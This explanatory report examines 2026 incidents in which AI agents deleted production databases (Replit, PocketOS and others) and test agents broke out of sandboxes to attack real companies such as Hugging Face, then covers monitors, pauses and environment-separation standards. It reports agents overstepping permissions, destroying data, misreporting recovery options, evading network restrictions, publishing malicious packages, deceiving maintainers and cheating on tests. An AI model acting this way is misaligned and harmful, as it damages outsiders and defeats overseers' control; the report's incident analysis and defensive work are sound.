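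Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", a period in which nobody may change a live system. He had also instructed the agent, in a file, to show him every proposed change and wait for permission. The model could read both rules, but it still had access to the database.

During the freeze, the agent reported that the database appeared to be empty. In Lemkin's screenshots, it then says it ran a command called db:push without permission and deleted the production database. Commands with that name usually change a database's structure to match the code. Fortune reported that the deleted records covered more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

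The agent also told Lemkin that no automatic backups existed and that he could not roll the database back to an earlier state. This was wrong, and he recovered the data. A user who believed the agent might have started rebuilding the records by hand.

Lemkin later said that the deleted data was real but that the product was a demo app, and he estimated his loss at about 100 hours of work. The incident was therefore less damaging than headlines about a company's wiped database suggested, but the same setup would have put a real business at equal risk.

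Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was already giving each application separate development and production databases. He also promised better rollbacks and a planning mode that lets users discuss changes with the agent without risking their code.

Replit states in its current documentation that the agent cannot modify the production database. For most applications, the agent can still read live data through a copy that Replit keeps up to date.

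Changes to the database's structure still pass from development to production. If the agent removes the phone number column from the development database because the new version of the application no longer uses it, Replit removes the column from production when the user publishes that version, and the live phone numbers are lost. Replit first flags changes that could remove data, offers a temporary copy of production for testing them, and waits for the user's approval. It also drops the data in a renamed column unless the user confirms that the change is a rename. The approval step protects users much less if they approve changes without reading them.

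Replit's *Data recovery* describes how to restore the production database after a user approves a harmful change. The user can choose any moment in the past 7 days on the cheaper plan, or 28 days on the more expensive one, so a user on the cheaper plan who notices missing phone numbers after ten days cannot recover them this way. Restoring the database does not restore the application's code, so the user has to roll back both to the same moment.

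Older applications took longer to separate. On Replit's previous database system, copying an application also copied its database address, so the original, the copy and their published versions all used the same records. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, nearly eleven months after Lemkin's posts.

### A staging task at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder, Crane, described in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how a coding agent deleted the company's production database. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor's, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

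According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it found a credential that did not match. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, and he did not know that it could also delete production volumes. The agent sent a single command to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give Railway instructions, and the deletion took nine seconds.

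Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so deleting the volume deleted them too. The newest backup PocketOS could still use was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had any record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He explains that the request carried a valid token, so the API carried it out as it would have done for an automated release script. If a person had deleted the volume from Railway's dashboard, the company would have waited 48 hours before erasing it, but the API erased it immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API and to deletions of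 backups.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens can be restricted. Crane writes that they cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource, so each one has unlimited power. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens for an account, a workspace or a project, and that a project token can be limited to one environment. Crane's token covered the whole account, the widest of these options. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. In sungkhum's forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, someone remarks that scoped keys "would be nice", which suggests that some customers were also unsure whether tokens could be restricted.

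If Abdelwahab's description is accurate, Crane was wrong that tokens could not be limited by environment. A token limited to staging could not have deleted the production volume. But Crane wanted to manage domains, and if those domains belonged to the live service, he would have needed a production token. His complaint that tokens could not be limited by operation is better founded. Abdelwahab describes no project token that can change domains but not delete volumes, and the only finer-grained permissions he lists are in a system for outside applications that act on a user's behalf.

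Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's own connection for agents, which offers them a fixed set of tools and leaves no token on the user's disk. His claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong, because the PocketOS agent did not confine itself to the tools it had been given. An agent using Railway's connection could send the same command if it found an old token elsewhere on the machine. The 48-hour delay would apply whichever route the agent took.

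Neither account explains why the agent deleted a production volume when it was supposed to be working in staging. The agent later wrote that it had assumed the volume was a staging one and had not checked whether staging and production shared it. Abdelwahab says only that it was a production volume.

Press accounts of the task differ from Crane's. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the agent misinterpreted a command to "clean up unused resources", but Crane's post does not mention that command. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, writes that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure instead of in a test environment. Crane says it was working in staging and reached live infrastructure through the token. He has an interest in how the incident is portrayed, but he is the only person involved who has described the task.

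The reports also conflict on whether PocketOS got its data back. Crane wrote his post before the recovery, and Jacobs treats the three months of missing records as permanently lost. Techzine also reported that recent data could not be fully recovered. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data again. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a 27 April message in which Crane confirms that Railway had recovered the data, though he does not say whether anything was missing. Railway told ABC News that it had used off-site disaster backups, according to Hoodline (2026). Full recovery is therefore the better-supported account, but the claim that nothing was lost depends on Railway's word.

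Crane did not know these off-site copies existed, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. PocketOS's customers lost a weekend's normal business largely because nobody could quickly find and restore a copy.

### Shorter and more doubtful cases

In July 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had wiped his website's database. He had connected the agent directly to the live database and allowed it to run commands and fix problems by itself. Antipov (2026) retells the post in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), a headline that quotes the agent's message to the developer.

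The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages a database's structure. One Prisma command compares two versions of the structure and may need a "shadow" database to do so. This is a disposable database that Prisma empties and rebuilds from a folder of recorded changes. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow, so Prisma emptied all 22 tables, including those holding the site's users and reviews. The folder was out of date, so two tables missing from it were deleted and not rebuilt.

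The website was a personal project, and the developer could restore much of the content from backups and other sources. His case is useful because the agent ran a comparison with one wrong address, not a command to delete anything. A person asked to approve each command could easily have approved this one.

The evidence about Amazon is less clear. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, blamed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, for a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2025. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* recounts the claim that Kiro had decided to delete and re-create the environment it was working in. One source, quoted by PC Gamer, said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention".

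Amazon answered that the cause was user error, "not AI". It said somebody had misconfigured a role, which is a named set of permissions, and that this could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It also said the interruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer enquired about it. Amazon called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". It also introduced mandatory peer review for access to production.

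Amazon's statement denies that Kiro caused the outage, but not that Kiro made the change. An AWS spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* added that Kiro requests authorisation by default and that users configure what it may do. This is compatible with the sources' account that engineers let it work alone. The two sides may agree on most of the events and disagree about which to call the cause. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer its own explanation.

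The last case may not involve an agent. In October 2026 the Swedish channel TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge* because the finished edit had disappeared. According to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*, unnamed sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server, and that several hundred days of work were lost.

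The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that TV4 first said it knew nothing of an AI agent, then said that no "independently acting" agent was involved, and finally attributed the loss to human error at Mastiff and "not AI". The second statement does not rule out an agent acting on somebody's instructions, but the third does not fit the sources' account unless TV4, like Amazon, was blaming the person who gave the agent access. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that the backup system failed and the raw footage survived. The "production server" in these stories is a machine for television production, and nobody has said whether Mastiff kept a separate environment for testing.

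| Case | Shared resource | Credential | Missing check | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit and SaaStr | One database for preview, testing and production | The agent's ordinary database access | No technical limit enforced the freeze | Lemkin restored the data, though the agent had called this impossible |
| PocketOS | One volume for live data and its backups | An account-wide token in an unrelated file | The API deleted without delay or confirmation | Railway used off-site copies; Crane confirmed recovery three days later |
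| Claude Opus 5 | The live database served as a disposable one | A direct connection with broad rights | No separate approval for commands that could reset tables | Partial; the developer rebuilt the rest |
| Amazon and Kiro (cause disputed) | Not disclosed | A misconfigured role | No mandatory peer review for production access | Service returned, after 13 hours according to unnamed sources |
| *The Challenge* (agent's role disputed) | Mastiff's server | Unknown | Unknown | The edit is lost; editors will cut the season again from raw footage |

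PocketOS already had a staging environment, so the separation of development and production that Replit later introduced would not have prevented the damage there. Searching for stray tokens would not have helped Lemkin, because his agent reached live data through the connection it used for its normal work.

### What an agent's confession is worth

Much of the publicity came from the agents' apologies. The Replit agent wrote that it had "panicked". When Crane asked the PocketOS agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken, and Crane presents this answer as the agent "on the record, in writing".

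When a user asks an agent why it ran a damaging command, the language model generates text that fits the conversation so far, as it does for any other question. The conversation then includes the command, its result and the user's angry messages. An apology fits well whether or not it describes the process that led to the command, so the answer may be correct but is not evidence of the cause.

Both confessions have faults. The Replit agent said it had run db:push because the database already appeared empty. If it was empty, the data had gone missing before the command ran, and the confession doesn't explain why. The same agent was wrong about the backups, and Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such an agent's statements instead of relying on them. The PocketOS agent confessed to breaking a rule against destructive *git* commands. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a disk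 at Railway is not a git command. The rule as quoted therefore did not cover the deletion, though the deletion plainly went against the rule's purpose.

Business Today writes that the agent in the PocketOS incident admitted to not verifying an "environment" tag, but the confession quoted in the same article doesn't mention such a tag.

A log of commands is better evidence because it can show whether the agent looked up the volume's environment before deleting it, and which files it opened to find the token. To learn why the model deleted the volume, engineers would have to run the task many times from the same starting point, change one thing, such as the wording of a rule or the volume's label, and count how often the model deletes the volume. None of the accounts of these cases describes such a test.

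### How the cases came to be known

These stories became public because somebody lost data, an AI agent was involved or suspected, and a person was willing to talk. If Railway had refused the agent's request, Crane would have had little to report. Such reports therefore leave out cases where a permission limit worked, so they cannot show how often separation prevents damage.

Press reports alone also don't show how often agents delete production data, because they don't include the number of projects in which agents had a route to live data, and they omit deletions that companies kept to themselves. Twenty reported deletions in a year would be one per 5,000 projects if there were 100,000 such projects that year, but one per 500,000 if there were ten million.

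The press also groups unlike incidents together. When Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes while correcting page numbers, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* listed the accident alongside PocketOS and the Swedish television edit. The notes were not on a production system, and the professor recovered them from Dropbox. In the television case, the agent's role was disputed. The number of stories in such a list therefore reflects which incidents editors found similar.

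The problem can carry over into incident databases. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is an entry in a monitor whose contents are not the OECD's official views. Its AI-generated summary records significant data loss. The entry is dated 27 April, the day Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data.

Most of these accounts each come from only one of the parties involved. Lemkin and the developer on Reddit described their own incidents. Crane had already contacted lawyers when he published his account, and Railway's reply also advertises its tools. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement about PocketOS from Cursor or Anthropic, although the two companies might have records that would help explain the agent's behaviour.

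### Agent error or access error

Each of these cases could be blamed on the agent or on whoever set up its access. The argument for blaming the access setup is that any program or person with the same permissions could have done the same damage.

The PocketOS incident is the best support for the first explanation. Crane's token had sat harmlessly in a file until the agent ran into a problem in staging, searched unrelated files for a key, and used the token to delete a disk. Nobody had asked it to do any of this, and a script written to change domains would have done only that. Crane stresses that he was paying for a leading model and had given it explicit safety rules. Abdelwahab's company has every reason to blame the agent, but he makes a fair point that an agent's actions are less closely tied to its instructions than a person's are.

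Earlier cases support the second explanation, since companies were losing data this way before they had agents. *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (The Pragmatic Engineer, 2024) describes how Google's cloud service deleted the systems of a fund worth $124 billion, and it mentions no AI agent. The deletion also reached the fund's copies in a second region. The fund survived because it kept another backup with a different company.

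In a separate rebuttal of press reports, Amazon says that an engineer at its online shop followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon classes the incident as user error, but says its own systems allowed the error to have a broader impact than it should have had. Because a person carried out the tool's advice, a rule that restricted only agents would not have prevented the incident.

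Both explanations can be true of the same deletion. The PocketOS database would have survived if the agent had not attempted the deletion or if Railway had not permitted it. The second explanation, that Railway permitted it, is more useful to a database owner. Crane can delete a token but cannot retrain Claude, and he himself argues that the API and the token system have to enforce the limits, rather than written instructions to the model.

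But the access explanation is often put too strongly, because an agent may cause damage more often than a person with the same access. Suppose that a programmer and an agent each issue one disastrous command in a million. The programmer runs 200 commands a working day, so she causes a disaster about once in twenty years. The agent runs 10,000 a day and causes one every 100 days. These figures are invented, but Abdelwahab does observe that agents move faster and take more turns than people. Access that was tolerable for a programmer may therefore be reckless for an equally careful agent.

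If the owner adds a 48-hour delay to every deletion and catches 95% of the disasters in time, the agent destroys data once in 2,000 working days. That is one-twentieth as often as before, but still more often than the programmer does without any delay.

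## AI tests and training runs that reached real systems

A 48-hour delay on deletions protects only the company that adopts it. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into the systems of companies not involved in the tests.

### Why a laboratory's tests can harm outsiders

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) accepts that a test network with only fictional contents may look low-risk. As in any environment, the risk also depends on permissions. To learn whether a model can write software or find security flaws, a laboratory has to let it run code and use tools, and some tasks also need software from the internet. The laboratory has to grant this access before it knows how the model will behave.

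*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave some employees a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and added new tests and monitoring before restoring some access.

Laboratories also deliberately remove safeguards for testing, so the models they understand least run with the fewest protections. Released models have filters that block requests for help with hacking, and a test with these filters on would measure the filters as well as the model.

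AI tests are also run many times, so reviewing only a sample can miss rare break-ins. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which the models had broken into real organisations. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had generally reviewed only a sample of its test records, after the runs had finished.

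### An open connection at an outside tester

Those six runs took place in environments built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers. Each was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic intended the environments to have no internet access, and the model was told in its prompt that it had none. The two companies had misunderstood each other, so the machines were online, and neither company noticed. The models could not reach Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data, but they could reach other companies' systems.

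In one exercise, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated target and attacked the real company in four runs. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In its fuller assessment that September, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public registry for Python software. The registry removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the firm's database. In the third exercise, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped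 after concluding in its written reasoning that the target was real.

Anthropic disclosed these incidents on 30 July 2026. It had started looking a week earlier, after OpenAI reported a break-in by its own models. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that the earliest known incident had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in records that its first search had missed, which strengthened the criticism. This incident dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

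OpenAI had a similar case with Irregular. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), OpenAI's models received internet access by mistake and broke into a real website that shared a fictional company's name. An unnamed source told Axios that the test environments had internet access for realism, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. If so, the tester may have normally designed its environments with the access that a laboratory calls a misconfiguration. A laboratory that isolates its own network still depends on the settings of every company that tests its models.

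### The service that OpenAI's sandboxes shared

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got around restrictions on internet access. The agents worked in sandboxes, many of which had no internet access, and most agents were meant to work alone. But all the sandboxes could reach one internal service, which let models install software packages and could itself download packages from the internet. Agents exploited previously unknown flaws in this service to reach the internet and leave messages for one another.

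This began in May 2026, while OpenAI was training research models that it did not plan to release. One internal team saw some of the activity late that month. In early July the agents overloaded and crashed the service, but the people who handled the outage did not know how much the agents had been communicating. They closed one known weakness, rebuilt the service and let the cybersecurity tests resume. By 8 July the agents were online again.

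They were looking for answers to their test questions, and some searched for them at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of its servers, took a limited amount of private data and collected credentials for its production systems. They also broke into an application that a customer was running at Modal, another cloud company. They then returned to OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. An OpenAI security alert on 19 July led to the discovery, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or products.

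Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI had software that monitors a model's written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. The company now estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident.

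The tests encouraged the agents to keep going. The main test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Most agents already had the right answer through cheating, but they carried on because the published version of the test also checks how a model found its answer. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack on Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

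Some agents refused to take part. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things", but his company still had to deal with intruders in its production systems.

OpenAI tightened its network restrictions in August, but another agent got past them on 20 September. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the agent slipped through a gap and queried a public chatbot. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that this happened during a training task. The query was trivial compared with breaking into a company, but it showed that the tighter restrictions were still incomplete.

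### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a different kind of incident because it had deliberately given the models internet access. It wanted to know what they could do with the resources of a capable human attacker, so it also had the developers' cybersecurity filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July 2026. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions by agents against real people or organisations, across ten of the runs.

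In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and used invented identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on someone's vigilance rather than a technical barrier. AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all runs within an hour. The sandbox kept the agents out of AISI's other systems, and none tried to break out.

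The overall failure rate was about 8% (ten of 122 runs), but it varied by model. Mythos 5 failed in nine of its 43 runs (21%), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. The overall rate would probably have been higher if AISI had given Mythos 5 a larger share of the runs.

The runs were also not independent, because later agents found and used accounts and instructions that one agent had left in public. Most of the 19 actions came from a single agent's sustained effort, so neither ten nor 19 is a count of separate failures.

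The figures are an even weaker guide to ordinary use. AISI had told the agents to attack something, and some prompts contained an error that made the exercise seem impossible to solve within its rules. Someone who asks a released model to summarise a contract gives it no such task, and the filters are on. OpenAI found that its own models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in a hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of ordinary ChatGPT.

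AISI has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing, but its 122 runs cannot show how rare it is there. Even at a much lower rate, heavy use could lead to many incidents.

### Three causes that press accounts blur

Nothing blocked Claude models from reaching the internet from their test environment, although Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that they "broke out" of an isolated one. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) used the same words. OpenAI's agents did break out. The difference matters because a wrong network setting, a false description of the environment and a model that ignores a correct limit each need a different remedy.

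| Case | Network | What the agents had been told | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Irregular | Open by mistake | That they had no internet access; nothing about which systems were in scope | Attacked real companies, in some runs after recognising them as real |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Restricted, with unknown flaws in a shared service | To attack a test target; one agent noted that this did not include Hugging Face | Got round the restrictions |
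| OpenAI, 20 September | Restricted, with a gap | Not reported | Queried a public chatbot |
| AISI | Open on purpose | Nothing against using the internet or deceiving people | Acted against real people and projects |

A wrong network setting is the simplest of the three to fix, because engineers can check before each test that the machine has no route to the internet. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

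The second cause was the statement "You do not have internet access" in the prompt. This becomes false if someone gets the network setting wrong, and a model that believes it may then treat a real website as part of the exercise. Anthropic now wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead, because that instruction still applies if the connection is open.

In July, Anthropic put most of the blame on these two causes and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model. In September, it put more of the blame on the model. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the responses the model had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies classified 79% of the responses as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real in its written reasoning only about 1%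 of the time.

The researchers also restarted the run from just before the model committed to the malicious package, and added stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of them, much as before. Only a message stating outright that the server was on the public internet made it give up its original plan every time, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs. The false prompt therefore does not fully explain what the model did, although a truthful one would probably have helped.

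Another of these experiments comes closest to isolating the third cause. The researchers restarted Mythos 5 near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder came immediately before the model's next step, the model stopped 90% of the time. When it came three steps earlier, the model stopped only 40% of the time, even though the instruction was correct and still fairly recent. Another model simulated the responses in these runs, which began in the middle of an attack, so a model given the same rule from the start might behave better.

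Anthropic also withdrew some of its earlier claims about what Claude had "believed", because they relied on what the model had written. The confessions of the Replit and PocketOS agents have the same weakness. In July, the company had been cautiously optimistic because its newest model stopped after identifying its target as real. When researchers reran that moment, the model usually continued, so Anthropic now thinks the stop may have been luck.

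### Pauses and new rules

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped models in its research clusters from running code or using internet-capable tools, then let individual projects resume after review. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward, as with Cursor's Composer) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold longer. In its August announcement, OpenAI set the strictest requirements for work on Astra, its next model, and kept many Astra projects paused until their environments met them.

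OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all tests and reinforcement learning in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It estimates that this adds 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they should pause the work. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after detection. A response within that time would have been fast enough to interrupt the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted days, but too slow to stop the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

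Anthropic's new monitor blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In Anthropic's tests on the summer's incidents, monitors of this kind reliably caught the behaviour. Another new set of monitors, which review the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because they treated the model's claim that everything was simulated as true.

Anthropic also paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. By 31 August the outside tests had resumed, along with most of the training. Outside testers must now commit to using, by default, a sandbox with no internet access, which they check before every test. They must also confirm that the task has a solution, state which systems are in scope, and monitor each run as it happens. The check for a solution would have helped AISI, which has since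 added its own.

Both companies suspect that flawed training contributed to their incidents. Anthropic tested this by training a model on 80 tasks that previous models had cheated on or that reviewers had found easy to cheat. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems, behaving worse than it had before the training. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can cause such behaviour, but not that it caused the incidents at Irregular. Anthropic looked for a single root cause of the Mythos 5 case and did not find one.

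After the September incident, OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models. That month it also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a separate model that had sometimes acted without permission and misreported what it had done.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that no reinforcement learning run on a leading model should continue without structured safety documents. Ideally, these would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that anyone can yet make a case for AI as rigorous as the ones in those industries.

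IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that, under OpenAI's guidelines, several senior managers should review each case, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, and any of them should be able to veto the run. If nobody answers a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company also recommends keeping records of agents' actions that nobody can alter, and using models from the run in progress to attack its own sandboxes. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and all the listed reviewers work for the company doing the training.

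### What has resumed and who has checked

In October, OpenAI announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it was resuming training of its leading models with stronger defences, including offline environments. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, sets out the current rule that such training should have no live internet access. A model also needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. This is a form of promotion that depends on evidence about the model's behaviour as well as on whether the software works.

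Anthropic has delayed the pre-training of new models by six weeks. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that the company made this decision independently of any security incidents.

Outsiders have examined the incidents more closely than the new defences. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face attack. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and June and most of the later intrusion into OpenAI's own network. METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. It has eight weeks, which it and Anthropic can extend, and access to employees and to records from outside the incident period. AISI plans to have METR review its case too.

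OpenAI tests its new training environment by having its strongest models try to escape from it. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may review the resulting decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. OpenAI's leaders have proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability, but they have not said who would enforce this.

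## How to separate the environments, layer by layer

Standards for separating AI environments already exist, though most are not binding. The most direct is the European standard EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). Provision 5.2.2-3 requires developers to build and tune their models in "dedicated environments" that are "backed by technical controls to ensure separation and principle of least privilege". Training data that isn't public "shall only be present in the training and development environments".

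The last requirement makes more sense as a ban on copying an assembled training set into production. Taken literally, it would stop the hospital from training on its patients' messages, because those messages also have to stay in the booking system. Even the narrower ban does not fit a system that trains continuously on live data, where OWASP accepts that part of the training data is in production.

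### Which rules are binding

The provision repeats, word for word, provision 6.3 of the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). The government published the code as a basis for the ETSI standard and calls it voluntary, so "shall" binds only organisations that choose to follow the code. ETSI adopted its version on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standards. It is now the common European text, but a company must follow it only if a law, regulator or contract requires it.

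Neither text is designed for academics who build and test AI systems purely for research and never deploy them. These researchers still have reason to contain their systems, because OpenAI's agents first got round their network limits while the company was training research models that it did not plan to release.

The May 2026 guidance on agents from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is also advisory. The agencies recommend isolating and segmenting agents to limit the damage from a failure, testing them in sandboxes before production, widening their access in phases, and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. They set no separate rule on development and production environments, although the Australian guidelines for software development do. The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which on a strict reading would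 rule out a refund tool.

The European Commission's *Article 15* gives the security requirements of the EU's AI Act, which is binding law. They apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These systems' technical safeguards must include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data or pre-trained components. If a system keeps learning in use, its developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. The article does not mention separate environments, so a developer could comply in other ways.

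These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An online shop's support model is probably not high-risk under either annex.

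### Data stores

Suppose the online shop with the refund tool now uses these texts to guide how it builds its environments. A customer writes that her kettle arrived broken, gives her address and asks for her $40 back. The shop wants to train its support model on her conversation.

OWASP gives five examples of areas in which an organisation can segregate training data. The shop might use them like this:

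| Area | What the shop keeps there | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | Closed conversations from production, still unmasked | An export program writes; the masking program reads |
| Data engineering | Conversations during masking and checking | Two data engineers |
| Training | Masked conversations that have passed the checks | An import program writes; the training program reads |
| Application development | A small masked sample | Engineers who build the refund tool, read-only |
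| External | Downloaded models and datasets awaiting checks | One engineer, with no access to the other areas |

Each night the export program sends closed conversations from production to the operational area, which serves as a quarantine. Software masks the customer's name and address, a data engineer checks a sample, and the import program then moves the masked version to the training area. The shop deletes the raw copy after a week.

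Splitting a single store into separate areas cuts the number of development staff who can read the kettle conversation and alter the training data from twenty to two. A thief who steals one of the other eighteen passwords can't read the raw conversation or directly poison the training data. The two data engineers' accounts then need the closest protection, and OWASP recommends monitoring for suspicious changes, such as edits outside office hours.

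Where the hardware supports it, confidential computing hides training data and model parameters from engineers even while programs are using them. This protects a customer's address in a training conversation, but it also prevents engineers from noticing a fraudulent bank account there.

Shops that do not want to pool their conversations could use federated learning. Each shop trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. OWASP says this lowers the risk that all the data leaks but raises the risk that some of it does. A dishonest central server can reconstruct some of the data from the changes, and any shop can send poisoned changes.

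### Accounts and credentials

The shop puts development, staging and production in three separate cloud accounts, each with its own logins. A key from one account then doesn't work in the others unless somebody deliberately grants it access. ETSI requires technical controls that ensure separation but does not prescribe separate accounts, so using them is a judgement. The best argument for them is the case of PocketOS, whose token for managing web domains could delete production volumes because it covered the whole account.

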